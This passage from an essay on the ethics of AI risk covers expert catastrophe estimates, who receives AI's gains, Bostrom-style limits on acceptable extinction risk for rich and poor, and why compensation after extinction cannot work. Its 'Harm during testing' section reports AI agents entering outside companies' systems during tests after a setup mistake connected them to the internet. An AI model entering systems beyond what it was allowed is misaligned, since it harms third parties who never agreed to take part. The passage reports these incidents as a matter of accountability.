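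The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as before. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or only a financial loss of more than $100 billion. At the U.S. Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life, a million deaths would count as $14.2 trillion, 142 times that loss. The study therefore shows that many experts expect serious harm, but doesn't give the chance of a million deaths. With practical precautions in place, five risks still had more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Two of them were the concentration of power, and inequality and unemployment.

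#### Harm during testing

AI tests have already harmed some third parties. OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four cases in which its own models entered outside systems during tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google have confirmed similar intrusions, as CNN and The Indian Express reported.

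The models entered the systems of companies that had never agreed to take part in the tests. The tests were a sensible precaution, meant to reveal dangers before the public faced them, but a developer that runs such tests carelessly can put third parties at risk.

Redress has so far consisted mainly of disclosure and legal action. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI* (2026). On December 4, Reuters cited a report that the European Commission planned to formally investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly starting that month. Such cases can end in fines or new safeguards without compensating the companies whose systems the agents entered.

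### Who would receive the gains

Shareholders would receive the profits from AI, but these might be a small part of its value. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept only about 2 percent of the value of their innovations, and that most of the rest went to consumers. If AI follows this pattern, users and patients will gain far more than investors. It may not if a few companies control the technology and it replaces much of the world's paid work.

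New medicines also take time to reach poor people, whereas a risk of extinction would affect everyone at once. Drug combinations that controlled HIV cost more than $10,000 a year in the late 1990s, and millions of Africans died without them. In 2001 an Indian company, Cipla, offered a version for about $350 a year. Prices usually fall eventually, but the first treatment to use CRISPR gene editing has a US list price of $2.2 million.

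Suppose a rich woman and a poor farmer each have 40 years left to live. If superintelligence succeeds, new medicine will reach her early and give her 60 years, but it will reach him late and give him 42. By Bostrom's simplest test, which compares launching now with never launching, the highest chance of extinction worth accepting is

- for the rich woman: 1 − 40/60 ≈ 33 percent
- for the poor farmer: 1 − 40/42 ≈ 5 percent.

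An average would hide this difference. If each exposed person must have reason to accept the risk, the farmer's limit applies, and that limit would be even lower if a safer launch were possible a few years later. Sharing the medicine sooner would raise his limit, so fair distribution is part of the case for taking any risk at all.

Some developers have promised to share their wealth. Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. According to *AI 161 Part 2*, OpenAI's foundation is worth more than $100 billion, but the spending it has promised for 2026 is less than 1 percent of that. Even $100 billion would come to only about $12 for each person on Earth. Gifts like these could pay for valuable medical research, but the donors choose who benefits, and people exposed to the risk can't claim a share. Häggström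 thinks that organizing a world of abundance well would require major redistributive policies, which governments would have to put in place well in advance.

### No compensation for extinction

Compensation after a catastrophe works only if someone survives to receive it. Nozick's idea of letting people sell, in advance, the right to compensation for their own deaths would also fail, because the buyers would be dead too. No court would remain to order a payment, so the threat of lawsuits can't deter a developer from causing the worst outcome.

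A developer could compensate people only in advance. Based on the U.S. Department of Transportation's value for preventing a death, compensation for a 1 percent chance of death would be $142,000 per person. For eight billion people, that comes to about $1.1 quadrillion, roughly ten times the world's annual output. The American figure is too high for poorer countries, and economists designed the method for much smaller risks, but even a tenth of the total would equal about a year of that output.
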